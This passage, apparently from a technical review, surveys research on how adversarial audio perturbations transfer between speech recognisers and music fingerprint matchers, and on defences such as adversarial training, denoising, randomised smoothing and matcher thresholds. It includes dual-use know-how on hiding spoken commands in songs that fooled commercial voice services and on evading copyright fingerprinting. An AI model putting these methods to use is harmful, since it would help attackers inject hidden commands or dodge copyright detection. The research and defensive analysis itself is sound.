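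For this targeted attack, the researchers took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and altered them until one copy output a chosen sentence, such as "open the door". A standard attack designed for speech produced 17,243 such recordings for 11 sentences. None made another copy output the chosen sentence or rank it among its ten most likely transcriptions. Projected gradient descent gave the same result, with no successes among 239,968 recordings. The results were no different when the copies shared a seed.

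These totals exaggerate the number of independent tests, because the program saved many versions of each attack. With 98 recordings and 11 sentences, the first attack covered at most 1,078 combinations. Even so, no successes in 1,078 would put the true success rate below about 0.3%. A recording counted as a success only if the second copy output the exact sentence, so the experiment doesn't cover attacks that only need to cause an error.

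Some perturbations did transfer when the chosen text was close to what the recogniser would have written anyway. For a recording of "Mary had a little lamb", for example, the second most likely transcription might be "Mary belittled a lamb". When the attack targeted the second most likely transcription, 6.5% of the quieter perturbations transferred, as did 40% of the louder ones that gave the surrogate high confidence. For the third most likely transcription, the rates were 3% and 31%.

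Abdullah and colleagues blame randomness in graphics processors, which can make two training runs differ even with the same seed. This explains why the copies weren't identical, but not why such small differences stopped every attack.

### Making perturbations robust to noise

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, suspected that the perturbations had overfitted to one copy of DeepSpeech. They used the same kind of attack but designed the perturbations to survive added noise and limited them to 200–4,000 Hz, with a filter like the one Yakura and Sakuma had used for playback through loudspeakers.

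They hid ten commands in two-second clips of songs, using one version of DeepSpeech as the surrogate. Five of the commands transferred to other systems. For each of those five commands, the table shows how many altered recordings fooled the surrogate and how many of those also fooled two of the targets.

| Command | Surrogate | Next version of DeepSpeech | Microsoft's speech service | Signal-to-noise ratio |
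|---|---|---|---|---|
| where is my car | 141 | 140 | 120 | 4.9 to 12.2 dB |
| how is the weather | 78 | 13 | 75 | 5.1 to 6.2 dB |
| open the front door | 59 | 10 | 13 | 5.3 to 8.5 dB |
| open the website | 69 | 0 | 30 | 3.9 to 7.3 dB |
| turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 87 | 4.9 to 9.3 dB |

The scoring was lenient, since a recording counted if the command appeared anywhere among DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcriptions or Microsoft's five. On Microsoft's demonstration website the counts were lower, at 69 for "turn off the light" and only 3 for "open the website". The perturbations were also loud, since at 5 dB the music has only about three times their power.

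Attacks sometimes failed to transfer even when the surrogate and target were closely related. The "turn off the light" attack nearly always fooled Microsoft's service, whose design was unknown, but never fooled the next version of DeepSpeech.

Chen and colleagues suggest that timing affects transfer. An attack can make one recogniser detect the word "weather" in 120 milliseconds of sound, although nobody could say it that fast. Another recogniser may divide the recording differently and miss the word. In the two-second clips, the hidden words lasted about as long as they do in normal speech, and these clips transferred better than clips of other lengths. The successful perturbations may therefore have worked partly because they resembled faint speech.

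The experiment shows that gradient-based perturbations can transfer between speech recognisers, but it doesn't show how much the filtering helped, because it included no run without the noise or the filter.

### Six factors in a small recogniser

In 2022, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, looked for the parts of a recogniser that block transfer (*Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*). They began with DeepSpeech, but the transfer rate stayed at zero whatever they changed, so they built a much smaller recogniser, with about 250,000 weights, that transcribed one-second recordings of the digits one to nine.

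Researchers trained five copies of a speech recogniser with identical settings and made 4,050 altered recordings, each of which gave the copy used as the surrogate more than 99% confidence in a chosen wrong digit. On average, another copy output the same wrong digit 42% of the time. The researchers then changed one feature of the experiment at a time, retrained the copies and repeated the attack.

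| Change | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Input: images of handwritten digits instead of sound | 19% |
| Features: trainable layers instead of MFCCs | 60% |
| Network: a convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
| Output: one label for the whole clip instead of a series of characters | 99% |
| Vocabulary: 30 words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Length: four digits instead of one | 4% |

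Changing the recogniser's output to a single label improved transfer the most. The original recogniser assigns a character to every short frame and then merges repeats into a word. A few wrong frames can turn "cat" into "hat", so the perturbation has to control nearly every frame. With a single label, it only has to change one decision.

A recurrent layer carries information from each frame to the next, so the output at one moment also depends on earlier sounds. Removing this layer more than doubled the transfer rate. Using MFCCs had a smaller effect, perhaps because they discard fine detail in the spectrum. This smaller effect agrees with the modest advantage that Esmaeilpour and colleagues found for MFCCs with environmental sounds.

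The image test is harder to interpret because Abdullah and colleagues flattened each picture into a line of 16,384 numbers and fed it through the speech pipeline, including MFCCs, which were designed for sound. Flattening also separates neighbouring pixels. In another test, perturbations transferred between ordinary image networks for handwritten digits 100% of the time. Training is random for image networks too, so randomness alone can't explain the failures with DeepSpeech.

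Longer phrases transfer less often because every word in them has to transfer. If each digit transfers independently 42% of the time, all four will transfer 0.42⁴ = 3.1% of the time, close to the measured 4%. If each word in a 15-word sentence also transferred independently 42% of the time, the whole sentence would transfer about two times in a million. Errors in neighbouring words are unlikely to be independent in a real recogniser, but a perturbation that is fairly reliable for one word can still be almost useless for a sentence.

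The percentages probably don't carry over to full-sized recognisers. When Abdullah and colleagues trained large recognisers without recurrent layers, the transfer rate was still zero. The attack on the small recogniser also had no cap on the perturbation, so the results don't show how loud a perturbation must be to transfer.

Several of these obstacles are absent from a music fingerprint matcher, which doesn't have to write a sentence.

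### How specific the target is

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, turned the effects of vocabulary and length into a more general argument. An attacker who targets a classifier with ten image classes chooses one of ten outputs. With a vocabulary of 170,000 words, a five-word sentence is one of

170,000⁵ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶

possible outputs. In information terms, the image attack fixes about 3.3 bits of the output and the speech attack about 87. Most of those word sequences are nonsense, but the number of plausible sentences is still enormous.

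An experiment with image classifiers tested the argument by making the attack more specific. The attacker chose which classes the network should rank first, second and so on, up to place k, instead of only the top class. The score was the share of those k places that matched the attacker's choice. It stayed above 95% on the surrogate, but on a second network it fell from more than 30% when k was 1 to about 10%, the level of random guessing, when k was large.

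Lower confidence may explain part of that fall. An attack that sets only the top-ranked class pushes that class towards 100% probability, while one that sets the top three might target probabilities of 55%, 28% and 17%. Less confident errors tend to transfer less well.

The other test used a less specific speech attack, in which the attacker only had to insert the word "But" before the correct transcription. Olivier and colleagues trained five small recognisers with different seeds and limited the perturbation to a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB. The attack worked on the surrogate at least 96% of the time and on the other recognisers 18% of the time on average (11% to 28% for individual pairs).

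These recognisers had a different design from DeepSpeech, so the contrast with the zero transfer rate for whole sentences isn't a controlled comparison. But the contrast fits the earlier result for "Mary belittled a lamb", where a target close to the original text also transferred.

### Self-supervised pretraining

Specificity makes targeted transfer difficult but not impossible. Olivier and colleagues also attacked newer recognisers, many of which start from a self-supervised encoder. They altered 85 audiobook sentences, each at most seven seconds long, so that a recogniser would output an unrelated sentence of similar length. The perturbations had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 dB.

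The attack used a large wav2vec 2.0 recogniser and a large HuBERT one as surrogates, and a third recogniser, Data2Vec Base, to choose which version of each perturbation to keep. It also left dropout on, which randomly disables parts of the surrogate in each round. In the plotted example, the attack without dropout progressed faster on the surrogate but stopped transferring. Like averaging over noise, dropout probably makes the attack rely less on details of one exact network.

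The results use the word error rate, which is the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number of words in the reference text. Targeted success is 100% minus the error rate measured against the attacker's sentence, so 50% means roughly half the words matched the attacker's. Untargeted success is the error rate measured against the words spoken, capped at 100% because the error rate can exceed that.

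| Target | Self-supervised pretraining | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, extra large | yes, same data as the surrogates | 80.9% | 100% |
| Data2Vec, large | yes, similar data | 66.0% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0, base | yes, similar data | 55.7% | 100% |
| WavLM, base | yes, more varied data | 21.7% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | yes, different data | 19.7% | 100% |
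| Speech2Text | no | 7.3% | 63.3% |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | no | 6.5% | 90.6% |

With louder perturbations (22 dB), targeted success rose on most of the pretrained recognisers but fell to 2.3% on Speech2Text and 1.2% on the SpeechBrain Transformer.

To isolate the effect of pretraining, Olivier and colleagues compared wav2vec 2.0 recognisers with and without it. They scored the attacks by characters instead of words, a measure on which two unrelated English sentences agree 15% to 20% of the time. Attacks succeeded at rates of 25% to 47% between separately pretrained recognisers, but only 7% to 11% when the surrogate was pretrained and the target wasn't.

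The recognisers without pretraining were also less accurate, with word error rates of 9% to 11% on unaltered speech. As a check, the researchers attacked two pretrained recognisers trained on very little transcribed speech, with error rates of 11% and 25%. Attacks from the large pretrained surrogates still succeeded 37% to 43% of the time, so low accuracy doesn't protect a pretrained target.

The evidence about surrogates is weaker. Attacks built on recognisers without pretraining succeeded only 2% to 3% of the time against pretrained targets. But attacks built on the pretrained recogniser with an 11% error rate also did poorly, succeeding 6% to 13% of the time against the large recognisers, so low accuracy may explain part of the difference.

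Olivier and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives recognisers more features in common. Speech is redundant enough that people can follow it even when most of its frequencies are missing. Two recognisers trained only to transcribe can therefore succeed with different subsets of the cues. A self-supervised encoder has to predict missing parts of the audio, which should push it to learn as many cues as possible. Olivier and colleagues didn't directly measure how much the recognisers' features overlap. The explanation would also fit the high transfer rates between detectors of synthetic singing, which start from the same families of encoder.

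### When any error will do

Evading copyright detection is more like an untargeted attack, which only has to cause a wrong transcription, than a targeted one, which has to produce a chosen transcription. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) compared the two kinds of attack on the same pairs of recognisers. Some of the recognisers shared an encoder, and others had learned theirs separately.

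In the table, a higher error rate against the spoken words means a more successful untargeted attack, while a lower error rate against the attacker's sentence means a more successful targeted attack. The untargeted perturbations had a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 dB. The encoders were either recurrent networks or Transformers, which relate all parts of a recording to one another.

| Surrogate and target | Encoder | Error on unaltered speech | Error after untargeted attack | Error against the attacker's sentence |
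|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent to recurrent | shared | 5% | 121% | 86% |
| Transformer to recurrent | separate | 5% | 14% | 96% |
| Recurrent to Transformer | separate | 4% | 34% | 108% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base to base, less transcribed training speech | same pretrained start | 6% | 80% | 48% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base to large | separately pretrained | 3% | 46% | 91% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large to base | separately pretrained | 4% | 37% | 63% |

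When the surrogate and target shared an encoder, the untargeted attack ruined the transcription, but the recurrent target model output few of the attacker's chosen words under the targeted attack. Targeted attacks mostly failed when the models had separate encoders, though untargeted attacks still caused many errors in some pairs of models.

Olivier and Raj also made perturbations using only a pretrained wav2vec 2.0 encoder, without any transcriptions. The attack pushed the encoder's features away from those of the clean recording. At 20 dB, this raised the error rate to 82% and 96% on two recognisers developed from that encoder, but only to 10% on a larger wav2vec 2.0 recogniser. An attacker may therefore need only the public encoder to disrupt a system developed from it, but the same attack can have much less effect on a larger model of the same type.

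The transcription-based attack in *Watch What You Pretrain For* caused far more errors on unrelated recognisers. It used two surrogates together and 10,000 rounds instead of 500, which probably helped.

### Starting from a quiet recording of the command

In 2024, Fang and colleagues transferred a targeted attack to commercial services without sending them any trial recordings. The attacker first generates a spoken version of the command and mixes it into a song at the lowest volume at which all the surrogates still recognise it. The attacker then adjusts the mixture on several surrogates in turn to make the command harder to hear while keeping the surrogates' transcription of it.

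With four surrogates, the attack worked for all ten commands on services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI, at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 21.9 dB. It also worked for all ten on each of 16 open recognisers, at an average of 19.7 dB. Two surrogates used convolutional networks and two used Transformers. All four were trained by ordinary supervised learning on transcribed speech, so some kinds of targeted transfer don't require self-supervised pretraining.

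The 100% success rate means that at least one altered recording worked for every command, though others may have failed. Fang and colleagues also reported a 100% success rate in a separate test with Apple's and Amazon's voice assistants, using recordings played through a loudspeaker. In that test, an average of 6.6 of the ten recordings for each command worked.

The choice of starting point probably matters a lot. The attack still succeeded for 81% of commands on average with only one surrogate, compared with 99% with two and 100% with four. Adding surrogates mainly made the perturbations quieter, by 5.35 dB between one surrogate and four.

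Listening through headphones, participants in a 38-person study reported background speech in 46% of the altered clips and recognised 23% of the commands after a second hearing. Through a laptop's speakers, the figures were 15% and 4%.

A faint spoken command contains cues that every recogniser has to use, so the perturbation doesn't have to create a sentence from features peculiar to one network, as the attack on DeepSpeech did. The method of adding a faint recording is hard to apply to copyright evasion, because the attacker wants to remove a match and no recording represents "no match".

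### Perturbing features instead of samples

Shared pretraining still makes a large difference to transfer. Nafez, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) found in *TransferBreaker* that perturbations made on public recognisers raised the average word error rate of fine-tuned versions of those recognisers from 16.4% to 92.6%.

Transfer between model families remains much weaker. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* that most waveform attacks made using Whisper-small, an OpenAI recogniser trained on transcribed speech, had little effect on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 recognisers.

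To cross this gap, they changed what the attacker perturbs. Their method passes the recording x through a self-supervised encoder E, adds a perturbation δ to the resulting features, and uses a vocoder V to turn the features back into sound:

x′ = V(E(x) + δ)

A vocoder is a network that generates a waveform from a compact description of speech. The attack changes only δ and keeps the vocoder and the encoder (a large WavLM) fixed. It uses gradients from Whisper-small to try to reduce the probability that Whisper-small assigns to the correct words. Two penalties discourage sudden jumps in the features and excess energy at high frequencies.

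The idea is that the encoder represents sounds using features that many recognisers share, such as how a vowel is pronounced. The vocoder then produces something like natural speech, whereas perturbing individual audio samples can exploit details that affect only the surrogate.

The attack raised the word error rate on Whisper-small itself from 4.75% to 75.43%. The rate reached 52.96% on the much bigger Whisper-large and was still 64.90% on Whisper-tiny after adversarial training. The attack also worked on recognisers of a different design, with error rates of 39.80% for HuBERT and 42.12% for wav2vec 2.0 without any defence.

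The choice of WavLM as the encoder may partly explain the HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 results, since all three are self-supervised networks. But Whisper-large, which is not self-supervised, made more errors than either HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0.

The drawback is that the attacker has to replace the whole recording with a synthetic copy. Resynthesis alone didn't cause the errors on Whisper-small, because the error rate was only 6.6% with the attack loss removed. Ten volunteers found no difference between the original and altered versions in 86% of pairs, and people transcribing the altered speech had an error rate of 5.47%. But a vocoder built for speech would probably damage a song, so the method is of little use to someone who wants to preserve a piece of music.

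The budget also differs, limiting the perturbation to a tenth of the size of the recording's features. This limit can't be converted into an ℓ∞ norm or a signal-to-noise ratio. To compare attacks, Liao and colleagues used the strongest settings for each attack that kept three automatic ratings of speech quality at 2.5 or above. The feature attack scored better on these ratings than ordinary projected gradient descent, but applying the same quality limits to both attacks doesn't make their perturbations equal.

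### What a low-pass filter removes

In a test relevant to the smoothing layer, the same experiments put a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, in front of Whisper-small. Liao and colleagues had computed every perturbation on the same model without the filter. The table shows Whisper-small's word error rates.

| Attack | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 6.45% |
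| Projected gradient descent | 61.06% | 16.28% |
| The same with momentum | 77.65% | 39.24% |
| Momentum and gradients from nearby points | 78.84% | 42.04% |
| Feature attack | 75.43% | 68.39% |

With the errors on unaltered speech subtracted, the filter removed 83% of the errors caused by projected gradient descent, 55% of those caused by the version with momentum, and only 12% of those caused by the feature attack. Much of the effect of ordinary waveform perturbations apparently depended on high frequencies, or on fine detail that the filter disturbed.

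This gives some support to Saadatpanah and colleagues' reason for smoothing the input to their surrogate. But the surrogate and the target were the same network apart from the filter, so the test doesn't measure transfer between different recognisers. It also didn't include an attack computed with the filter in place, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could recover the lost effect by using lower frequencies.

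One attack in the experiments used a related kind of smoothing, correcting each step with gradients from random points nearby, much as averaging over noise does. Against four adversarially trained versions of Whisper-small, it produced error rates of 30% to 39%, compared with 16% to 17% for the attack that used momentum alone. Speech-quality ratings were nearly identical for the two attacks, so the gain probably didn't come from degrading the speech more. This result suggests that smoothing the loss surface can help perturbations transfer in audio as well as in images, at least between versions of one recogniser.

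## What can the operator of an audio system do?

Keeping a model private stops outsiders from computing gradients on it, but this gives little protection if the operator built it from a public model. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) four public speech recognisers on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic speech. Perturbations computed on the public versions alone, at a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB, raised the fine-tuned versions' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. At 27 dB the perturbation has about 1/500 of the speech's power, and a listener may hear it as a faint hiss in the pauses.

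More private training data hardly helped. With 1,000 hours of Polish speech instead of 30, the error rate under attack fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points, to about 82%. The damage can also be hard to spot because the output can look like an ordinary transcript. Whisper transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching.

Secrecy seems to protect a system more when it works differently from the attacker's surrogate. The fingerprinting method Chromaprint, for example, still matched every track that Kazempourradi and colleagues had altered to fool CLAP. Another fingerprinting method, the ISCC Audio-Code, missed 27% at the loudest setting and 3% at the quietest. But a small pitch shift, which requires no surrogate, evaded both methods. So an unusual design may stop a transfer attack and still be easy to evade.

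### Training on perturbations from the public model

Standard adversarial training computes each perturbation on the model being trained, then trains that model to give the right output despite the perturbation. Nafez and colleagues instead compute the perturbations on the fixed public model, because the attacker they defend against will do the same.

The first-order approximation shows the difference. Let L be the private model's loss on the unaltered recording and g its gradient. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves every sample by ε in a direction uᵢ, which is +1 or −1 according to the sign of the public model's gradient. Standard training tries to lower

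L + ε · Σ|gᵢ|

while training on the public model's perturbations tries to lower

L + ε · Σ gᵢuᵢ

Suppose a recording has two samples, with g = (3, −4) and u = (1, 1). The attack changes the loss by 3ε − 4ε = −ε, so it already fails. Standard training would still add a penalty of 7ε and push both slopes towards zero, which may reduce accuracy without helping against this attacker. But a different attacker, who moves the samples in the directions (1, −1), would raise the loss by the full 7ε.

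The team also found that perturbations causing more errors tended to shift the recogniser's internal features further. They therefore added a penalty,

(1/d) · ‖h_private(x + δ) − h_public(x)‖²

where h is the encoder's output and d is the number of values in it. The penalty pulls the private model's features for the altered recording towards the public model's features for the clean one. Because the public model is fixed, the private model can't satisfy the penalty by giving every recording the same features.

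An attacker who knows about the defence can apply it to the same public model, using other speech, and attack the result. To prepare for this, half of the training perturbations use a mixture of both models' gradients:

(1 − t/2) · g_public + (t/2) · g_private

The attack scales both gradients to the same size and raises t from near 0 to 1 over its rounds. It therefore follows the public model at first and weights the two models equally by the end, which favours perturbation directions that work on both.

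Across all four recognisers and three languages, the complete defence, TransferBreaker, reduced the average error rate under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, while standard adversarial training reduced it to 42.8%. The next table gives results for the parts of the defence separately, averaged over Polish and Portuguese on three of the recognisers. The adaptive attacker trained a surrogate with the defence on audiobook recordings.

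| Training | Unaltered speech | Attack from the public model | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.9% | 91.4% | not reported |
| Standard adversarial training | 17.2% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| Public-model perturbations | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| The same with the feature penalty | 15.2% | 21.2% | 56.0% |
| Complete defence | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

Switching to public-model perturbations brings most of the benefit against the simple attacker, but leaves the model more exposed to the adaptive attacker than standard training does. The mixed gradients fix that weakness but give slightly less protection against the simple attacker. Against the adaptive attacker, the complete defence is only about 2 points better than standard training. The team did not repeat the training runs, so a gap that small could be chance.

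An ensemble attack using six surrogates raised the error rate on Polish by a further 2 to 3 points. All six were snapshots from a single training run, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker with several different recognisers. Other attacks designed to transfer well, or to run for longer, added at most 3.6 points to the main attack's results from the public model.

The defence raised the average error rate on unaltered speech from 16.4% to 18.9%, while standard adversarial training raised it to 20.3%. Training Whisper-medium with the defence took 5.2 hours per pass through the Polish data, compared with 0.42 hours for ordinary fine-tuning, but the finished model runs no slower. Nafez and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks on digital files, so they did not show how well the defence stops an attacker who wants the system to output a particular sentence or who plays the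 recording through a loudspeaker.

### Filtering and denoising the input

An operator who can't retrain a model can try to clean each recording before passing it to the model. Nafez and colleagues tested two such methods on Whisper-medium. One was CleanUNet, an ordinary speech denoiser. The other was a diffusion purifier, which adds noise to the recording and then uses a generative network to remove it, ideally along with the perturbation.

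| Defence | Polish, unaltered | Polish, attacked | Portuguese, unaltered | Portuguese, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 86.7% | 12.5% | 83.6% |
| CleanUNet | 10.9% | 64.2% | 14.2% | 62.5% |
| Diffusion purifier | 23.1% | 51.8% | 29.4% | 54.4% |
| TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 24.2% | 15.1% | 21.7% |

The denoiser did little harm to ordinary speech but left most of the attack's effect. The purifier removed more of the effect but more than doubled the errors on unaltered speech. The attacker had not even prepared for either method, since the perturbations were made using only the public recogniser.

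*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) describes another way to clean a recording, by converting it to a mel spectrogram and rebuilding the waveform with a vocoder. This discards detail that the spectrogram doesn't hold. The method may work poorly against perturbations that resemble natural variations in speech, such as those in Liao and colleagues' feature attack, which kept most of its effect after low-pass filtering.

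Attackers can also include a filter in the surrogate. The smoothing layer in Saadatpanah and colleagues' attack on copyright detection already does something similar, so smoothing uploads before matching them would mainly remove high frequencies, which the attack depends on least.

### Randomised smoothing

In randomised smoothing, the operator adds different Gaussian noise to many copies of the recording, classifies each copy, and takes a vote. A small perturbation barely changes the distribution of noisy recordings that the classifier receives, so it can barely change the vote.

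This argument leads to a guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so p = 0.99 gives R = 2.33σ. The operator has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, and the guarantee holds at the confidence level of that estimate. As *RRISE* (2026) notes, it covers every perturbation within the radius, whatever its source. This makes the method attractive when nobody knows which surrogate an attacker will use.

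The guaranteed radius is tiny for audio. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) certified classifiers of spoken keywords and environmental sounds using 10,000 noisy copies of each recording. At the highest noise level, the median certified perturbation had a signal-to-noise ratio of 66 dB for the keywords and 73 dB for the environmental sounds. The 27 dB perturbations that defeated the fine-tuned speech recognisers were about 90 times as large in amplitude as the 66 dB ones.

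The 7 dB gap between the two collections comes entirely from clip length, which was one second for keywords and five for environmental sounds. The radius limits the perturbation's total ℓ2 norm, so in a longer recording the same total is spread over more samples. At the same noise level, a 30-second song would get a certificate of about 81 dB.

More noise would enlarge the radius, and the keyword classifier could probably have tolerated more, since its accuracy stayed near 92% at every level tested. In these experiments the median radius was 3.2σ, the most that 10,000 copies can establish at the chosen confidence level. But certifying a 27 dB perturbation on a one-second clip with the same number of copies would require noise about 5 dB louder than the recording.

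Where the operator adds the noise also matters. Park and colleagues certified slightly more environmental sounds by adding noise to the mel spectrogram (68.4%) than to the waveform (65.5%). But the spectrogram certificate covers changes to the spectrogram, and the operator can't directly convert it into a limit on changes to an uploaded file. Ordinary processing can also reduce the share of sounds certified. When the program clipped the noisy waveform to between −1 and 1, the share of keywords certified at the lowest noise level fell from 92% to 80%.

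Smoothing can still help in practice against perturbations too large to certify. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) reports good results under an ℓ∞ budget, although smoothing's guarantee is for the ℓ2 norm. Smoothing requires a classifier that stays accurate when noise is added, and the speaker recogniser in that work had already been trained on noisy and echoing speech.

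Voting is harder in speech recognition, because 100 noisy copies of a sentence typically produce 100 different transcriptions. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) therefore aligned the transcriptions from 16 copies and voted word by word. They also adapted their attacks to the defence by averaging gradients over 16 noisy runs. The table shows how loud a targeted perturbation had to be to succeed against DeepSpeech2, a recurrent recogniser.

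| Defence | Word error rate on unaltered speech | Signal-to-noise ratio of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.01, with retraining | 11% | 14 dB |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.02, with retraining | 14% | 8 dB |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.02, without retraining | 31% | 5 dB |

The attack always succeeded eventually, but with the stronger smoothing people could easily hear it. MP3 compression did almost as well as the weaker smoothing in this test. Compression did worse against untargeted attacks, which made every word wrong at 20 dB with compression but only at 10 to 15 dB with smoothing.

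Olivier and Raj also proved a guarantee for transcriptions. If sufficiently more than half of the noisy runs produce transcriptions within a chosen error rate of a sentence, more than half will still do so after a small perturbation. Checking this takes thousands of runs for each recording. Certifying images is slow too, and *RRISE* puts the time for 50,000 of them at over 1,500 hours on graphics processors, or nearly two minutes each. A fingerprinting service would have to repeat its database search for every noisy copy of every upload.

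### Comparing several recognisers

A perturbation that fools only one recogniser will make its transcript differ from those of other recognisers. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, used this difference to detect adversarial examples. They ran DeepSpeech alongside its next version and the speech services of Google and Amazon. DeepSpeech transcribed one altered recording as "a sight for sore eyes", while the Google and Amazon services both returned the original "I wish you wouldn't".

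The detector converts each transcription into a code for its pronunciation, so that words that sound alike count as similar. It then scores how closely DeepSpeech's transcription resembles each of the others and passes the scores to a small classifier. On 2,400 ordinary and 2,400 altered recordings, it was right 99.88% of the time. The comparison recognisers have to be accurate, however, because the detector's accuracy fell below 80% with a weaker one.

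The result depends on attacks transferring poorly between recognisers. None of the altered recordings in the main test was designed to fool several recognisers, and in 2018 nobody had a reliable way to make recordings that did. Zeng and colleagues therefore simulated such attacks by assigning the fooled recognisers the similarity scores of ordinary recordings. A detector trained on the real attacks caught only 30% to 65% of the simulated attacks that fooled three of the four recognisers.

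Training the detector on the simulated attacks raised its accuracy to 97%, but it then flagged 3.5% of ordinary recordings as attacks. It also needs at least one recogniser that the attack hasn't fooled. An operator can no longer count on having one, because Fang and colleagues' attack fooled four commercial services and 16 open recognisers.

Untargeted attacks may be easier to detect by comparing the transcripts of two recognisers, because two that both fail will often produce different wrong transcripts. Zeng and colleagues caught more than 90% of recordings spoiled by loud random noise, with a threshold that wrongly flagged about 5% of ordinary ones. They did not test calculated untargeted perturbations.

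For fingerprinting, the operator would instead have to run two matchers and act when either finds a song. If an attack fools both, they return "no match", just as they would for an original song. Pairing CLAP with Chromaprint this way would have caught all the tracks altered to fool CLAP, but each extra matcher adds its own false matches.

### Where to set a fingerprint matcher's threshold

A lower threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more original uploads by mistake. Suppose a database holds 10 million songs, and an upload shares, by chance, an average of one aligned hash with each wrong song. If these chance matches follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, the threshold has the following effect.

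| Aligned hashes needed for a match | False matches |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 per upload |
| 12 | 1 in 120 uploads |
| 14 | 1 in 22,000 uploads |

On a service with a million uploads a day, raising the threshold from 12 to 14 aligned hashes would cut daily false matches from about 8,300 to 45. But an attacker who leaves 12 or 13 aligned hashes in a copied song would then escape detection.

Requiring two more matching hashes would remove nearly all the false matches that occur by chance. False matches between real songs are harder to remove, because two lawful songs may use the same drum sample. An operator could reduce the harm by sending uploads with borderline scores to a slower check instead of blocking them at once. This would allow a lower first threshold, but it would require more checking.

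### Why training on ordinary noise is not enough

A better matcher could ease this trade-off by keeping the scores of altered copies high. Araz et al. and Singh et al. trained their fingerprinting networks on ordinary damage such as echoes and compression, but neither team chose the damage to hurt the network as much as possible.

The first-order approximation shows why that choice matters. If δ is random noise with an average of zero, the terms gᵢδᵢ average to zero as well, however steep the gradient is. The average loss over the noise is approximately

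L + (σ²/2) · Σ ∂²L/∂xᵢ²

so training on noise mainly reduces the curvature of the loss. Adversarial training instead adds the term ε · Σ|gᵢ|, which directly penalises a steep gradient. A network can therefore do well on thousands of noisy examples and keep a slope that an attacker can follow. Echo and compression aren't random noise of this kind, but nothing in the training aims them along the gradient either.

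Saadatpanah and colleagues recommended adversarial training for copyright detectors in 2019, but no published audio fingerprinting system appears to use it yet. The nearest evidence comes from sound classification. In *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (2020), adversarial training made every network more resistant to six attacks but considerably reduced their performance on ordinary recordings. In a fingerprinting system, such a loss could mean more missed copies or more false matches.

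Adapting the method to neural fingerprints looks straightforward in principle. The training program could replace some of the random damage with the perturbation that moves a recording's vector furthest. Retraining would normally change the fingerprints of all the registered songs, so the operator would have to recompute them. A penalty like TransferBreaker's, which pulls the features of altered recordings towards those that a fixed older network computes from the clean versions, might avoid some of that work. Nobody seems to have tested this on music.

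An operator who trains a robust model should also be careful about publishing it, because Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained image networks make better surrogates than ordinary ones.

### Measuring the risk when the surrogate is unknown

An operator can't test every model that an attacker might use as a surrogate. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) propose testing a deliberately varied sample. The sample should include surrogates that closely resemble the target and others that don't, so that the tests cover different kinds of weakness. The operator then fits a regression to the results to estimate the overall risk.

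They measure resemblance with centred kernel alignment. The operator runs the same recordings through both networks and, for each network, makes a table K or M of how similar its features are for every pair of recordings. After centring each table, so that every row and column averages zero, the score is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼMᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Mᵢⱼ²)

The score is the cosine between the two tables. A score near 1 means that the networks group the recordings in nearly the same way, even if their individual features look nothing alike.

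Cox and Bunzel suggest counting a surrogate as similar if its similarity score is above about 0.55 and as dissimilar if it is below about 0.35. They call for more than two surrogates, with at least one of each kind, and prefer five or more. The thresholds come from convolutional image networks, whose similarity scores with one another are mostly between 0.32 and 0.57, so the operator of an audio system would have to find new ones. The paper contains no experiments and doesn't specify the regression, so it is more useful for choosing tests than for calculating a probability.

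Five surrogates are also very few. Suppose an operator draws five at random from all those that attackers might use, and every attack fails. At 95% confidence, the share of surrogates that would succeed could still be as high as 45%, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. If the operator draws 59 and every attack fails, the limit falls to about 5%. That share is an attacker's chance of success only if the attacker also chooses at random, and a real attacker will look for the surrogate most likely to work.

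Operators can supplement the sample with attackers who know progressively more about the system. Nafez and colleagues did this for TransferBreaker. The table averages their results for Polish and Portuguese on Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0. The two models had an average word error rate of 17.0% on unaltered speech.

| What the attacker has | Word error rate |
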